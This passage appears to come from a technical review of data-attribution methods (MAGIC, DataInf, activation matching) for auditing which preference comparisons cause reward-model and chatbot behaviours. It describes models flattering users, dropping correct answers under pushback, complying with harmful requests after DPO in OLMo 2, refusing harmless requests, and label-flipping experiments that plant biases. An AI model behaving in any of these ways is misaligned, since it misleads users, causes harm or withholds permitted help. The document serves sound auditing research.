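MAGIC fixes all randomness, so it predicts how one particular model would have turned out if certain examples had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. Most earlier methods predict the average over many training runs.

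An auditor may need a prediction for one model or for the average over training runs. A developer who wants to know which comparisons made a released chatbot flatter its users is asking about one model. Predicting whether deleting those comparisons would keep flattery out of the next version requires the average, because the next training run will have a different seed and data order. The deletion itself also changes the order. MAGIC's calculation leaves a gap in the batch where a comparison was removed, but in ordinary training the later comparisons would move up to fill it, which changes every batch after it. Support size also uses the average, so a search for fragile behaviours mainly needs the average.

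Rankings of individual training examples can differ greatly between runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). The kinds of data that mattered were much more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as among all blocks, and this pattern recurred across runs. A comparison ranked at the top in one run may therefore be unremarkable in the next, even if other comparisons of the same kind take its place.

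Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds turns them into predictions about the training procedure. If one DPO run costs $2, as in the earlier estimate, a MAGIC pass costs $6 to $10 and 20 seeds cost $120 to $200, still far below the $2,000 for a thousand runs on random subsets. For the retraining check, the auditor can copy *LoRIF*'s design for single removals, in which the runs with and without an example shared their starting values and data order. This should remove some of the retraining noise from each difference, and averaging over many such pairs reduces the rest.

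### Influence that changes sign

Rankings might differ between runs partly because an example's effect can depend on when the model sees it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, showed this with a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example of a dog helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made its predictions about sparrows worse. Retraining without the dog confirmed this reversal. In another test, the researchers left an example out for only part of the training, which did the most damage when the example's influence was at its peak.

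They also found that influence changed sign during training in Pythia, a family of open language models. At first, training on opening brackets helped the models predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this soon reversed. They estimated influence statistically at saved checkpoints, without retraining the models.

MAGIC adds up an example's influence over the whole training run, which can hide changes in that influence along the way. An example that contributed +3 early and −3 late has a total of 0. The total is the right quantity for a support size, because removing the example removes both contributions. But if the model sees each comparison only once, that comparison's influence comes from a single moment in training, and reshuffling the data could make a helpful comparison harmful. A score of zero from one data order is therefore weak evidence that a comparison has no effect.

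### Random removals and the worst ten

The tests of MAGIC removed data at random, but a search for fragile behaviours needs to find the small set whose removal weakens a behaviour most. If a behaviour rests on ten near-identical comparisons out of 10,000, about 90% of random 1% subsets include none of the ten, and only about 0.4% include two or more. A method could therefore have a linear datamodelling score close to 1 and still badly mispredict the effect of removing all ten.

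The first-order prediction may well be wrong, because exact derivatives do not prevent masking, as the two painkiller comparisons showed. Overlap between their members, rather than their size, makes the effect of removing such sets hard to predict. First-order predictions worked very well for the random subsets in the Gemma test, which each contained about 3,000 examples.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found a related failure. The influence scores of their worked examples averaged close to zero because strongly helpful and strongly harmful examples roughly cancelled out, so removing all of them should have made little difference. When the researchers removed them in a longer training run, the model solved none of 200 test problems, while models trained with the same number of random blocks removed solved 148 on average. The worked examples were the only data in the test's format, which may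 account for much of the effect.

MAGIC is therefore better suited to nominating comparisons for removal and retraining, preferably in groups of near-duplicates, than to measuring a support size directly.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves a limit on the error in predicting the effect of deleting training data. The limit applies to any deletion set, not only typical ones, if the training procedure satisfies a stability condition. It is not known whether preference tuning meets this condition.

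### One pass for each behaviour score

A MAGIC pass explains one number, which can be an average over 500 prompts, so a refusal score needs only one pass. Explaining the model's response to each of the 500 prompts separately would take 500 passes and cost $3,000 to $5,000 at the assumed price.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of backward passes by combining prompts. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so a pass on a weighted mixture of prompts gives their influence scores combined with the same weights. Their method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of mixtures and approximates each prompt's scores from the results. Each backward pass also needs an extra forward calculation.

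SPELL uses fewer passes but is considerably less accurate. With 50 passes for 500 images on CIFAR-10, it had a linear datamodelling score of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for 500 exact passes. On a language model with 92 million parameters, adapted to short stories, SPELL scored 0.39, compared with 0.995 for exact passes. With 100 passes, SPELL's scores rose to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the language model.

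A companion method, MAGE, reconstructs the largest influence scores more precisely but gives little information about prompts with small scores. On CIFAR-10, the quarter of images with the largest scores accounted for 99% of the sum of squared scores, so the overall error can be low even when results for most of the other images are poor. An auditor with a dozen suspected behaviours would do better to run a dozen exact passes. Sketching makes more sense as a first screen of hundreds of prompts, followed by exact passes for the suspicious ones.

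In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) avoid differentiating through training. They assign the training examples to overlapping subsets and, for each subset, train a small add-on that shifts a frozen model's outputs towards the text in that subset. They then measure how each add-on changes the loss on a test prompt, and search for a short list of training examples that would explain those changes. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters, the method took 9.9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 116 hours for AirRep, the most accurate earlier method they tested.

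STRIDE's linear datamodelling scores on four models trained from scratch were 0.16 to 0.18. AirRep scored 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller ones. These scores are not directly comparable with MAGIC's, because attributing the whole of pretraining is a harder task, but they are too low for either method to pick out ten training comparisons.

A short list of training examples from STRIDE is not evidence that a behaviour depends on only a few, because STRIDE is designed to find a short list, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for any prediction. Each add-on imitates further training on a subset, so it is better evidence of whether those examples are sufficient for a behaviour than of whether they are necessary.

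### Choosing a method

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on three practical tasks: selecting training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing factual statements to their sources. No method was best on all three, and simpler tools sometimes did as well or better. The comparison did not include MAGIC.

The search for toxic examples is the closest to an audit for fragile behaviours. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones, which made the trained models behave less safely. They then tested whether attribution methods could find the unsafe examples. The methods were much less accurate when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples but teach the opposite. Attribution methods might confuse comparisons in the same way, because a comparison that rewards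 refusing a request can contain the same two answers as one that rewards complying with it.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) likewise found that redundant documents and distractors make it harder to trace facts to their sources. Scoring each document by its few most influential words or word fragments, instead of by the average over all of them, improved the results.

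### Untested on preference tuning

None of the experiments with MAGIC, sketched metadifferentiation, STRIDE or the methods in DATE-LM trained a reward model or used DPO. *GUILD* (2026) has since applied MAGIC to imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy demonstrations, but that does not involve comparisons either. Dagli and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a preference-tuning dataset, but only as text for ordinary fine-tuning. STRIDE scored 0.40 on it and AirRep 0.46. Those scores come from only five subsets, so swapping two neighbouring ranks changes the correlation by 0.1.

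In principle, MAGIC should also work for DPO and reward models. Both train on a fixed set of comparisons with a differentiable loss that is summed over them, so each comparison can have its own weight. The same pass could estimate the effect of flipping a label. The auditor would add a reversed copy of each comparison with a weight of 0, then combine the predicted effects of removing the original and adding the copy.

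Prediction is harder for reinforcement learning with a reward model, because a comparison affects the language model only indirectly, and the answers the model learns to give become the next round of training data. *RL-IF* (2026) tested influence scores in a simple game with this kind of feedback. Scores that accounted for the changing data correlated at 0.69 with the measured effects of single removals, compared with 0.54 for TracIn, though the margin of error on the TracIn figure was wide. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) adapts TracIn to PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used on language models. It scores the answers a model produces during training, so an auditor would still have to trace the rewards for those answers back to the comparisons behind them.

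## Tracing length and flattery bias in a reward model to single comparisons

Reward models often learn to prefer long or flattering answers, partly because the people who label comparisons sometimes prefer them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, altered some labels in real preference data to favour such answers, trained reward models on the result, and tested whether influence scores could find the altered labels.

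Min and colleagues used two sets of 15,000 comparisons from data that the AI company Anthropic had collected on which replies people find helpful. In one set, they picked a random fifth of the comparisons and made the longer reply the winner of each. The longer reply had already won about two thirds of these, so this flipped 984 labels (6.56% of the set). For the other set, they had two language models rate how flattering each reply was, from 1 to 5, and flipped labels where the loser was slightly more flattering than the winner. This changed about 626 labels (4.17% of the set). They then trained a reward model on each set, starting from the open language model Llama-3-8B and adjusting only an add-on with 42 million parameters.

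### Influence scores for a large reward model

The calculation is the one used for leaderboard votes, with a network's gradients in place of the vectors that record who played whom. Let $\ell_i=-\log\sigma(m_i)$ be the loss on comparison $i$, where $m_i$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ be the total loss on a separate validation set. The influence score is

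$$\mathcal{I}_i=-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i=\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla m_i.$$

A positive score means that giving comparison $i$ more weight would raise the validation loss.

$H$ has 42 million rows and columns here, far too many to invert. DataInf, an approximation published in 2023, replaces $H$ with the average of the simple matrices $v_jv_j^\top+\lambda I$, where $v_j=\nabla\ell_j$ and $\lambda$ is a small constant. It then inverts each of these separately and averages the inverses:

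$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{v_jv_j^\top}{\lambda+v_j^\top v_j}\right).$$

With this formula, computing an influence score takes only dot products between gradients.

But the average of the inverses differs from the inverse of the average. In a model with one parameter and $\lambda=0.1$, where half of the gradients are 1 and half are 0, the average matrix is 0.6 and its inverse is 1.67. DataInf instead averages the two inverses, 0.91 and 10, which gives 5.45. With one parameter, this error scales every influence score equally and doesn't change their ranking, but with many parameters it can distort some directions more than others. Nobody can compute the exact scores for a model of this size, so Min and colleagues judged the approximation by how well it found the flipped labels.

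Storage was the other obstacle. Each gradient takes up 160 MB, so 100,000 of them would need 15.6 TB. Min and colleagues shuffled the entries of each gradient, multiplied each entry by a random sign, and added the entries up in 65,536 equal bins. They used the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. This roughly preserves dot products. If a bin holds two entries, the product of the two compressed gradients is

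$$(s_1a_1+s_2a_2)(s_1b_1+s_2b_2)=a_1b_1+a_2b_2+s_1s_2(a_1b_2+a_2b_1),$$

and the last term is zero on average because the signs are random. The compressed gradient takes up 256 KB, and 100,000 of them fit in 24.4 GB.

Compressing that many gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and found the flipped labels about equally well. The stored gradients can be reused, so scoring another behaviour should require little more than computing the gradients of a new validation set. MAGIC requires a new pass through training for each behaviour.

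### The validation set defines the behaviour

An influence score measures how a training comparison affects the loss on a validation set, so the auditor has to choose a set on which the behaviour causes errors. For length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that favours long answers gets these wrong, so the labels that taught it this bias have positive scores. For flattery, they used 171 comparisons in which the less flattering answer was preferred.

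The results depended heavily on this choice. When the set consisted of comparisons whose longer answer had won, the method ranked most of the flipped labels below the others, because those labels help a model do well on that set. Concise answers from a different dataset worked, but less well. The size of the set mattered less, and about 50 comparisons were enough.

Shorter winners may also differ from longer losers in other ways, such as containing fewer mistakes. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions on pretraining data, warns that a training example can score highly because of a feature that tends to accompany the one being traced. Its safeguard is to train a second model without the data that supposedly taught the property and check that it lacks that property.

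### How well the scores found the flipped labels

The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking by | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
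| Distance from validation data (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Both models are from 2024, and a current one might do better.

Even with an AUC of 0.8, an auditor has to read many comparisons to find the flipped labels. When the method caught 80% of the labels flipped for length, it also flagged 34% of the unflipped ones. About 790 of the 5,500 flagged comparisons, or one in seven, had flipped labels. For flattery, about one in sixteen did.

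Some of those false alarms may have been real labelling errors, since annotators already favoured long answers before anyone altered the data. To check, Min and colleagues trained on the original labels and took the 100 comparisons that did the most harm on the concise set. Four people, two of them co-authors, judged these without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with the label in 47 cases, agreed in 38 and called 15 a tie. They disagreed with the label in only 13 of 100 random comparisons. In one flagged comparison, someone locked out of their car asked whom to call, and the original annotator preferred a long answer about an app for getting a jump-start to a short one suggesting roadside assistance.

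The result for flattery was weaker. People judged 55 of the top 100 labels wrong, compared with 33 of the random ones. Many of the disagreements are probably matters of taste, since people rejected a third of the labels chosen at random.

### Flipping the labels back

Min and colleagues also retrained the reward model after flipping the labels with the highest influence scores. For length, the smallest batch was 492 labels, half the number they had altered, and flipping it raised accuracy on the concise comparisons from 49.9% to 54.5%. Accuracy reached 59.4% with 984 flips and 64.1% with 1,476. A model trained on the original labels scored 58.5%.

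Each further batch of 492 therefore added nearly the same amount, between 4.6 and 4.8 percentage points. If a handful of comparisons had caused most of the bias, the first batch should have produced most of the gain. The similar gains suggest that the bias was spread over many labels, as expected after flipping labels in a random fifth of the data. A few labels could still account for much of the first 4.6 points.

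But each flip also adds a comparison that the shorter answer wins. With 1,476 flips, accuracy on comparisons won by the longer answer fell to 38.1%, below the 41.8% of the model trained on the original labels. So the reward model may simply have learned the opposite bias.

The accuracies in the length experiment are also odd. Across both kinds of comparison, even the model trained on the original labels agreed with annotators only 49% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 68% in the flattery experiment. Either the length model had learned very little about which answers people prefer, or the table contains an error. The weakness of the flattery results is the small validation set. The first batch of about 313 flips raised the number of correct answers from 95 to 106 out of 171, the second added none, and the third added 17.

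Min and colleagues did not remove any comparisons or try smaller batches, so their experiments don't establish how few comparisons account for either bias, or whether removing those comparisons would end it.

### Five comparisons or nine hundred

Detection accuracy can't fill this gap. Suppose an auditor measures length bias as the extra reward the model gives to the longer of two equally good answers, and considers the bias gone if this falls below 0.085. Suppose also that the 984 flipped labels together raise the extra reward from 0 to 0.984, that their effects are additive, and that the other comparisons have no effect.

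If each flipped label contributes 0.001, removing 899 of them leaves exactly 0.085, so one more must be removed and the support size is 900. If instead five labels contribute 0.18 each and the other 979 share the remaining 0.084, removing those five is enough, and the support size is 5.

A detector could rank the comparisons in the same order in both cases and so have the same AUC, say 0.8, because AUC depends only on the order. The AUC would hardly change even if the detector missed the five labels that matter. Moving all five from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by 5/984, to 0.795.

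To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to remove the top 5, 50 and 500 comparisons and retrain each time.

### Removing comparisons and retraining

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) did remove comparisons, though their aim was to improve a reward model. They used a model with 1 billion parameters and about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries, leaving out the texts that had been summarised. They approximated the product of $H^{-1}$ and each validation gradient with conjugate gradients, an iterative method, instead of DataInf.

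Removing the 10% of comparisons with the most harmful scores raised accuracy by 1.5%. The test set had 1,000 comparisons, so the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.5 percentage points, and the authors say the gain is not statistically significant.

Removing helpful comparisons had a much larger effect. A second ranking, by gradient similarity, leaves out $H^{-1}$ and takes the dot product of the training and validation gradients. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence score left it at about 56%. The two rankings largely agreed about the most harmful comparisons but hardly at all about the most helpful ones. An auditor looking for the comparisons that a good behaviour depends on should therefore try more than one ranking and compare them by retraining.

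Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) ran a larger experiment on length and formatting bias in *Patterning in Practice*. They changed the weight of every comparison instead of deleting some. They sampled many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model and recorded each version's loss on a given training comparison and on a set of test questions. If versions with a lower loss on the comparison also tend to have a lower loss on the test questions, then giving that comparison more weight should improve the test result. The covariance between the two losses serves as an influence score and doesn't require inverting $H$. They used these covariances to calculate a weight for each comparison, then retrained the model.

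The reward model had 9 billion parameters. On test questions where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. Where the better answer had those features, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and this drop was part of the target. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The weights were chosen using the same benchmark that measured the gain. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

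The new weights also made the reward model much worse at judging replies to safety-related prompts that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to a small class of training comparisons and confirmed the link with an ablation. Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding a reward model behaviour that rests on only a few comparisons. However, it explains damage done by the new weights, and the number of comparisons behind the original length bias is still unknown.

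### Whether a comparison matters equally to every model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, computed influence scores for models trained with DPO. They replaced $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, so their score is the gradient similarity that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested. They tuned two small language models on 5,000 comparisons, split the comparisons into thirds by score, and continued training on each third separately.

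The middle third worked best. Training on the lowest third made the models worse at distinguishing winners from losers in new comparisons. With the highest third, the average margin on new comparisons kept growing, but the loss fell and then rose. Zhang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a few margins become very large while many others shrink. They suggest that a validation set captures human preferences imperfectly, so the comparisons that fit it best aren't necessarily the best to train on. But leaving out $H^{-1}$ may also have affected which comparisons were in the highest third.

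A comparison that is poor training material can still cause a particular behaviour, so none of this makes moderate scores the right place to look for fragile behaviours.

Computing the scores for the larger model, which had only about 1 billion parameters, took 10 hours on one graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues therefore devised a substitute that needs no gradients and took five minutes. It keeps comparisons in the middle range on two measures: the DPO margin, and how much the loss on a comparison differs between the model and a copy trained on the validation set. After preference tuning on the 64% of the data selected this way, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the version from before this tuning in 84.0% of cases on one test, compared with 77.6% after tuning on all the data.

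The selected comparisons differed between models, but they overlapped more within a model family than across families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a comparison which helps one model may harm another. Wang and colleagues, however, found that weights computed on their 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in models from the same family with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a model from another family.

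These results are compatible because the combined effect of thousands of weights on a common bias can carry over even if the ranking of individual comparisons does not. Similarly, the important kinds of arithmetic data were stable across training runs, while the rankings of single blocks were not. When a behaviour rests on only five comparisons, the differences between individual comparisons can't average out in this way, so an auditor should measure its support again on each model.

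### From the reward score to the language model's behaviour

A biased reward model affects users only once reinforcement learning passes the bias on to a language model. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tried to attribute changes in behaviour to training data at each stage of training. They used DataInf with a different loss for each stage: the text-prediction loss for imitating good replies, the reward-model loss for reinforcement learning, and the DPO loss for DPO.

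They note that attribution can't be applied in this way to the language model after reinforcement learning, so they used the reward model as a stand-in. Their scores estimate how much each comparison made the reward model favour the language model's later answers over its earlier ones. They did not retrain any model to check the scores.

Li and colleagues summarise each stage by dividing all the scores by the largest absolute score and taking the mean. They write that a low mean typically indicates that a few examples drive most of the change, but the mean can also be low because positive and negative scores cancel. It is about 0.02 if one comparison scores 1 and all the others score 0.02, but also if half of them score 1 and the other half −0.96. The share of the top $k$ comparisons would measure concentration better.

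The behavioural results are more informative. Models agreed with stereotypes far more often after tuning, and most of the increase came from the imitation stage, before the models were trained on pairs of answers. That stage used the winning answers from the same comparisons, so each comparison affected the model twice. An auditor who deletes a comparison only from the reward model's data may leave its main effect in place.

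Even a correct influence score for the reward model can't be read as influence on behaviour. The ideal solution to the reinforcement-learning problem, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, shows why. Let $f(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer is flattering and 0 otherwise, let the behaviour score $B$ be its average over prompts and answers, and let $\psi_i(x,y)$ be the influence of comparison $i$ on the reward for answer $y$. Differentiating gives

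$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial w_i}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big(f(x,y),\,\psi_i(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

A comparison encourages flattery only if it raises the reward for flattering answers more than for the other answers that the language model actually gives, because raising the reward for every answer equally has no effect on behaviour.

For example, suppose a few comparisons raise the reward for flattering answers by 0.2 relative to other answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The log-odds of a flattering answer then rise by 2. This same change in reward raises the rate of flattery from 50% to 88% if the language model would otherwise flatter half of the time, but only from 0.1% to 0.7% if it would otherwise flatter once in a thousand answers. A smaller $\beta$ enlarges the effect, and Li and colleagues used 0.05.

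An auditor could estimate the covariance by sampling answers from the tuned language model and computing how much each comparison influences the rewards of those answers. This would be a reasonable way to choose which comparisons to remove, but it assumes that reinforcement learning reaches the ideal solution, and real training usually stops well short of it.

Methods that trace influence through reinforcement learning, such as *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score the model's own answers rather than the comparisons used to train the reward model. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) estimates the effect of these answers within a single round of training, and *RL-IF* follows that effect through later rounds. In a spacecraft-landing game, some training samples that looked harmful within one round turned out to be beneficial later.

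On two simulated robots, leaving out each sample's effect on the data generated in later rounds barely changed the accuracy of the *RL-IF* scores, but accuracy was low either way, with linear datamodelling scores of about 0.2. This shortcut may also be less reliable for comparisons, because a comparison used to train the reward model affects the rewards in every round, while a single answer is used only briefly.

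To test whether the suspect comparisons affect the language model's behaviour, an auditor would have to remove them, retrain the reward model, repeat the reinforcement learning, and measure the behaviour again, with several seeds at both training stages. DPO avoids the separate reward model stage because it trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

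## Harmful compliance learned from preference pairs in OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the comparisons it uses for DPO, along with copies of its OLMo models from before and after that stage. Outsiders can therefore remove comparisons from a real preference-tuning run, repeat the run and see what changes. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) for a fault that nobody had planted. The paper is from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

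Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 refuses certain harmful requests. After DPO, it answers some of them, but only if the user adds an instruction about form, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 requests of this kind from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, generated 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini score the answers for harm. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply during DPO. For one request, it rose from 0% to 95% with a word limit but stayed at 0% without one. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

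### Matching activations instead of gradients

To find the comparisons responsible, Xiao and Aranguri looked at activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes as it processes each token. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activation vector for the answer $y$ to prompt $x$, at one layer of the reference model (the version just before DPO). For each of $P$ harmful requests $x_p$, let $y_p^{\text{old}}$ be the reference model's refusal and $y_p^{\text{new}}$ the tuned model's harmful answer. The average difference between them gives a direction for the behaviour:

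$$b=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big[a(x_p,y_p^{\text{new}})-a(x_p,y_p^{\text{old}})\big].$$

Each comparison gets a vector of the same kind, from its winner and its loser, and a score for how closely the two directions agree:

$$d_i=a(x_i,y_i^w)-a(x_i,y_i^l),\qquad s_i=\frac{b\cdot d_i}{\|b\|\,\|d_i\|}.$$

This score, the cosine similarity, runs from −1 to 1. A high value means the winner differs from the loser in much the same way as the new answers differ from the old refusals.

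To build $b$, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 prompts written by Grok 4 and kept the 150 requests for which harmful answers appeared only after DPO and only with the formatting instruction. As a check, they added $b$ to the reference model's activations while it was writing. The model then complied with more harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present. So the direction seems to capture this particular behaviour rather than harmful content in general.

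The score leaves out two parts of an influence score, the residual $\sigma(-m_i)$ and the inverse of $H$. This is useful for an audit because near-identical comparisons shrink one another's residuals, which lowers their influence scores. Here every copy gets about the same score, however many there are, so removing the top of the ranking tends to remove all the copies together. The disadvantage is that the score doesn't account for whether the model had already learned what a comparison teaches, or whether thousands of others teach the same thing. It also ignores the length of $d_i$, so a pair of nearly identical answers can rank as high as a pair of opposites.

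The highest-ranked comparisons included requests for crude or sexually explicit comic writing, often with detailed instructions about style. In these, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked comparisons had similar requests, but the refusal was preferred.

Many of the preference labels that Xiao and Aranguri suggest are systematically wrong may be defensible individually, even if together they taught the model something its developers presumably did not want. Ai2 had several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4o grade the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the winner, and the loser was a random choice from the rest. A grader that scores answers on following instructions will probably give a refusal a low score. Some of the refusals that won were unnecessary, including one that declined to write a sarcastic critique of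 a children's television programme.

### Removing and swapping comparisons

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO from the reference model. The reductions below are relative to a model retrained on all 378,000 comparisons.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked comparisons | 63% |
| Swap winner and loser in the 30,000 highest-ranked | 78% |
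| Remove every comparison with an answer by any of four models | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 comparisons had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following. Swapping their labels slightly lowered the mathematics score, and both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Swapping labels reduced the behaviour more than removing comparisons did, but by a smaller margin than studies of image and text classifiers might suggest. In those studies, one wrong label had as much effect as five or more removals. Here, 30,000 swaps left 22% of the behaviour and 30,000 removals left 37%. However, the classifier studies measured how many changes were needed to reach a fixed result, while this one measured the effect of a fixed number of changes. Perhaps far fewer than 30,000 swaps would have matched the 30,000 removals.

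Two other rankings served as baselines. The first ranked comparisons by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity scores for the winner and loser. Asking GPT-5-mini to consider instruction following as well did not help. The second used LESS, a gradient-based approximation to influence. Xiao and Aranguri adapted it to DPO by training a small add-on to the model on 5% of the comparisons, then matching each comparison's gradient against the gradients of 150 examples of the harmful behaviour.

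Scoring the full dataset by activations took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor, or $30. The gradient method took 128 hours, or $320, and the language-model judge cost $500. Activations also gave the largest reduction with 30,000 removals, but the other two methods did better at the smallest removal size.

That matters when searching for fragile behaviours, because the search depends on ranking the first few comparisons well. An average direction may recognise a broad class of comparisons well but be poor at picking out the most damaging ones within it. Xiao and Aranguri did not test MAGIC, which follows the actual training run and might rank those comparisons better.

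### Thousands of comparisons

The 30,000 comparisons are 7.9% of the dataset. If every comparison had contributed equally, removing them would have cut the behaviour by roughly 8%. The comparisons selected by the ranking therefore mattered about eight times as much as average. The behaviour is concentrated in these comparisons, but it depends on far more than a handful. The largest removal had the largest effect, and more than a third of the behaviour remained after it.

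The result gives an upper limit on the support size. If the threshold is a 63% reduction in the behaviour, removing 30,000 comparisons is enough, and a better ranking might need far fewer. For the most fragile image classifications, the best method found sets about 15 times smaller than the older methods did, but the same improvement here would still leave 2,000 comparisons. The published results cover removals of 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 comparisons, so they don't directly test removing only the top 5 or 50. A tiny set could account for most of the behaviour only if all three rankings had failed to put it near the top, which seems unlikely.

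The count also depends on how strongly other comparisons pushed against the behaviour. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Aranguri grouped random prompts and random comparisons by the similarity of their vectors. Harmful requests that the tuned model newly answered fell into two groups. One group matched comparisons that rewarded complying. The other matched comparisons that rewarded refusing, so the model had learned the opposite of what the most similar comparisons rewarded. Suppose that 40,000 comparisons push towards compliance and 35,000 equally strong ones push against it. Removing 5,000 of the 40,000 then makes the two sides equal, although all 40,000 contributed to the behaviour.

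Activation matching doesn't always work this well. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that removing up to 60,000 comparisons barely reduced one kind of sycophancy in OLMo 3, and *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports similar failures for behaviours learned in an earlier training stage.

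### Which models wrote the answers

The largest reduction came from dropping every comparison in which any of four language models had written either answer. Twenty models had written the answers in OLMo 2's comparisons. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's winning answers fell among the 3,000 highest-ranked comparisons and picked the four models with the highest shares.

This removal is much less targeted than the others. If each of the 20 models had written an equal share of the winning and losing responses, about 37% of the comparisons, or roughly 140,000, would include at least one of the four models. The 84% reduction may therefore have required removing several times as many comparisons as the 63% reduction did. Xiao and Aranguri tried four rankings, each of which selected a different set of four models, and the 84% reduction came from the best one. That ranking used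 each comparison's highest similarity to any one of the 150 examples, instead of its similarity to their average.

Still, the choice of models clearly mattered, and four sources are easier to inspect than 30,000 comparisons. The experiment doesn't show whether any one source could sustain the behaviour alone. Testing that would require keeping one source and dropping the others, as in the earlier count of sources that each suffice.

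Blank and colleagues' study of OLMo 3 suggests why it matters which models wrote the responses. The rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the comparisons contained no clear examples of this. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B had written every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model gave in to users more than 20 times as often as the smaller one.

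When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but swapped which model wrote the preferred responses and which wrote the rejected ones, the tuned model complied only 0.6% of the time. They also repeated DPO with responses from other pairs of models. The log ratio $\ln(s_w/s_l)$ explained 76% of the variance in the tuned models' compliance rates, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the compliance rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses, respectively.

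The ratio between the two answer-writing models' rates of harmful compliance matters more than how high those rates are. When the preferred answers came from a model that complied with harmful requests 46% of the time and the rejected answers from one that complied 27% of the time, the tuned model complied 18% of the time. Qwen3-32B complied only 14% of the time, but when it wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the tuned model's rate was at least 35%. An auditor who knows which model wrote each answer can therefore estimate some effects of a preference dataset by testing those models, without reading the comparisons.

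### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Other researchers have tried to make such predictions from the comparisons themselves. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, the set of about 260,000 comparisons that Ai2 built for OLMo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They clustered features that respond together and sorted the comparisons into groups with similar content.

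For a cluster of features $R$ and a comparison $i$, let

$$u_i=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g\in R}\big(\mathbf{1}[g\text{ active in the winner}]-\mathbf{1}[g\text{ active in the loser}]\big).$$

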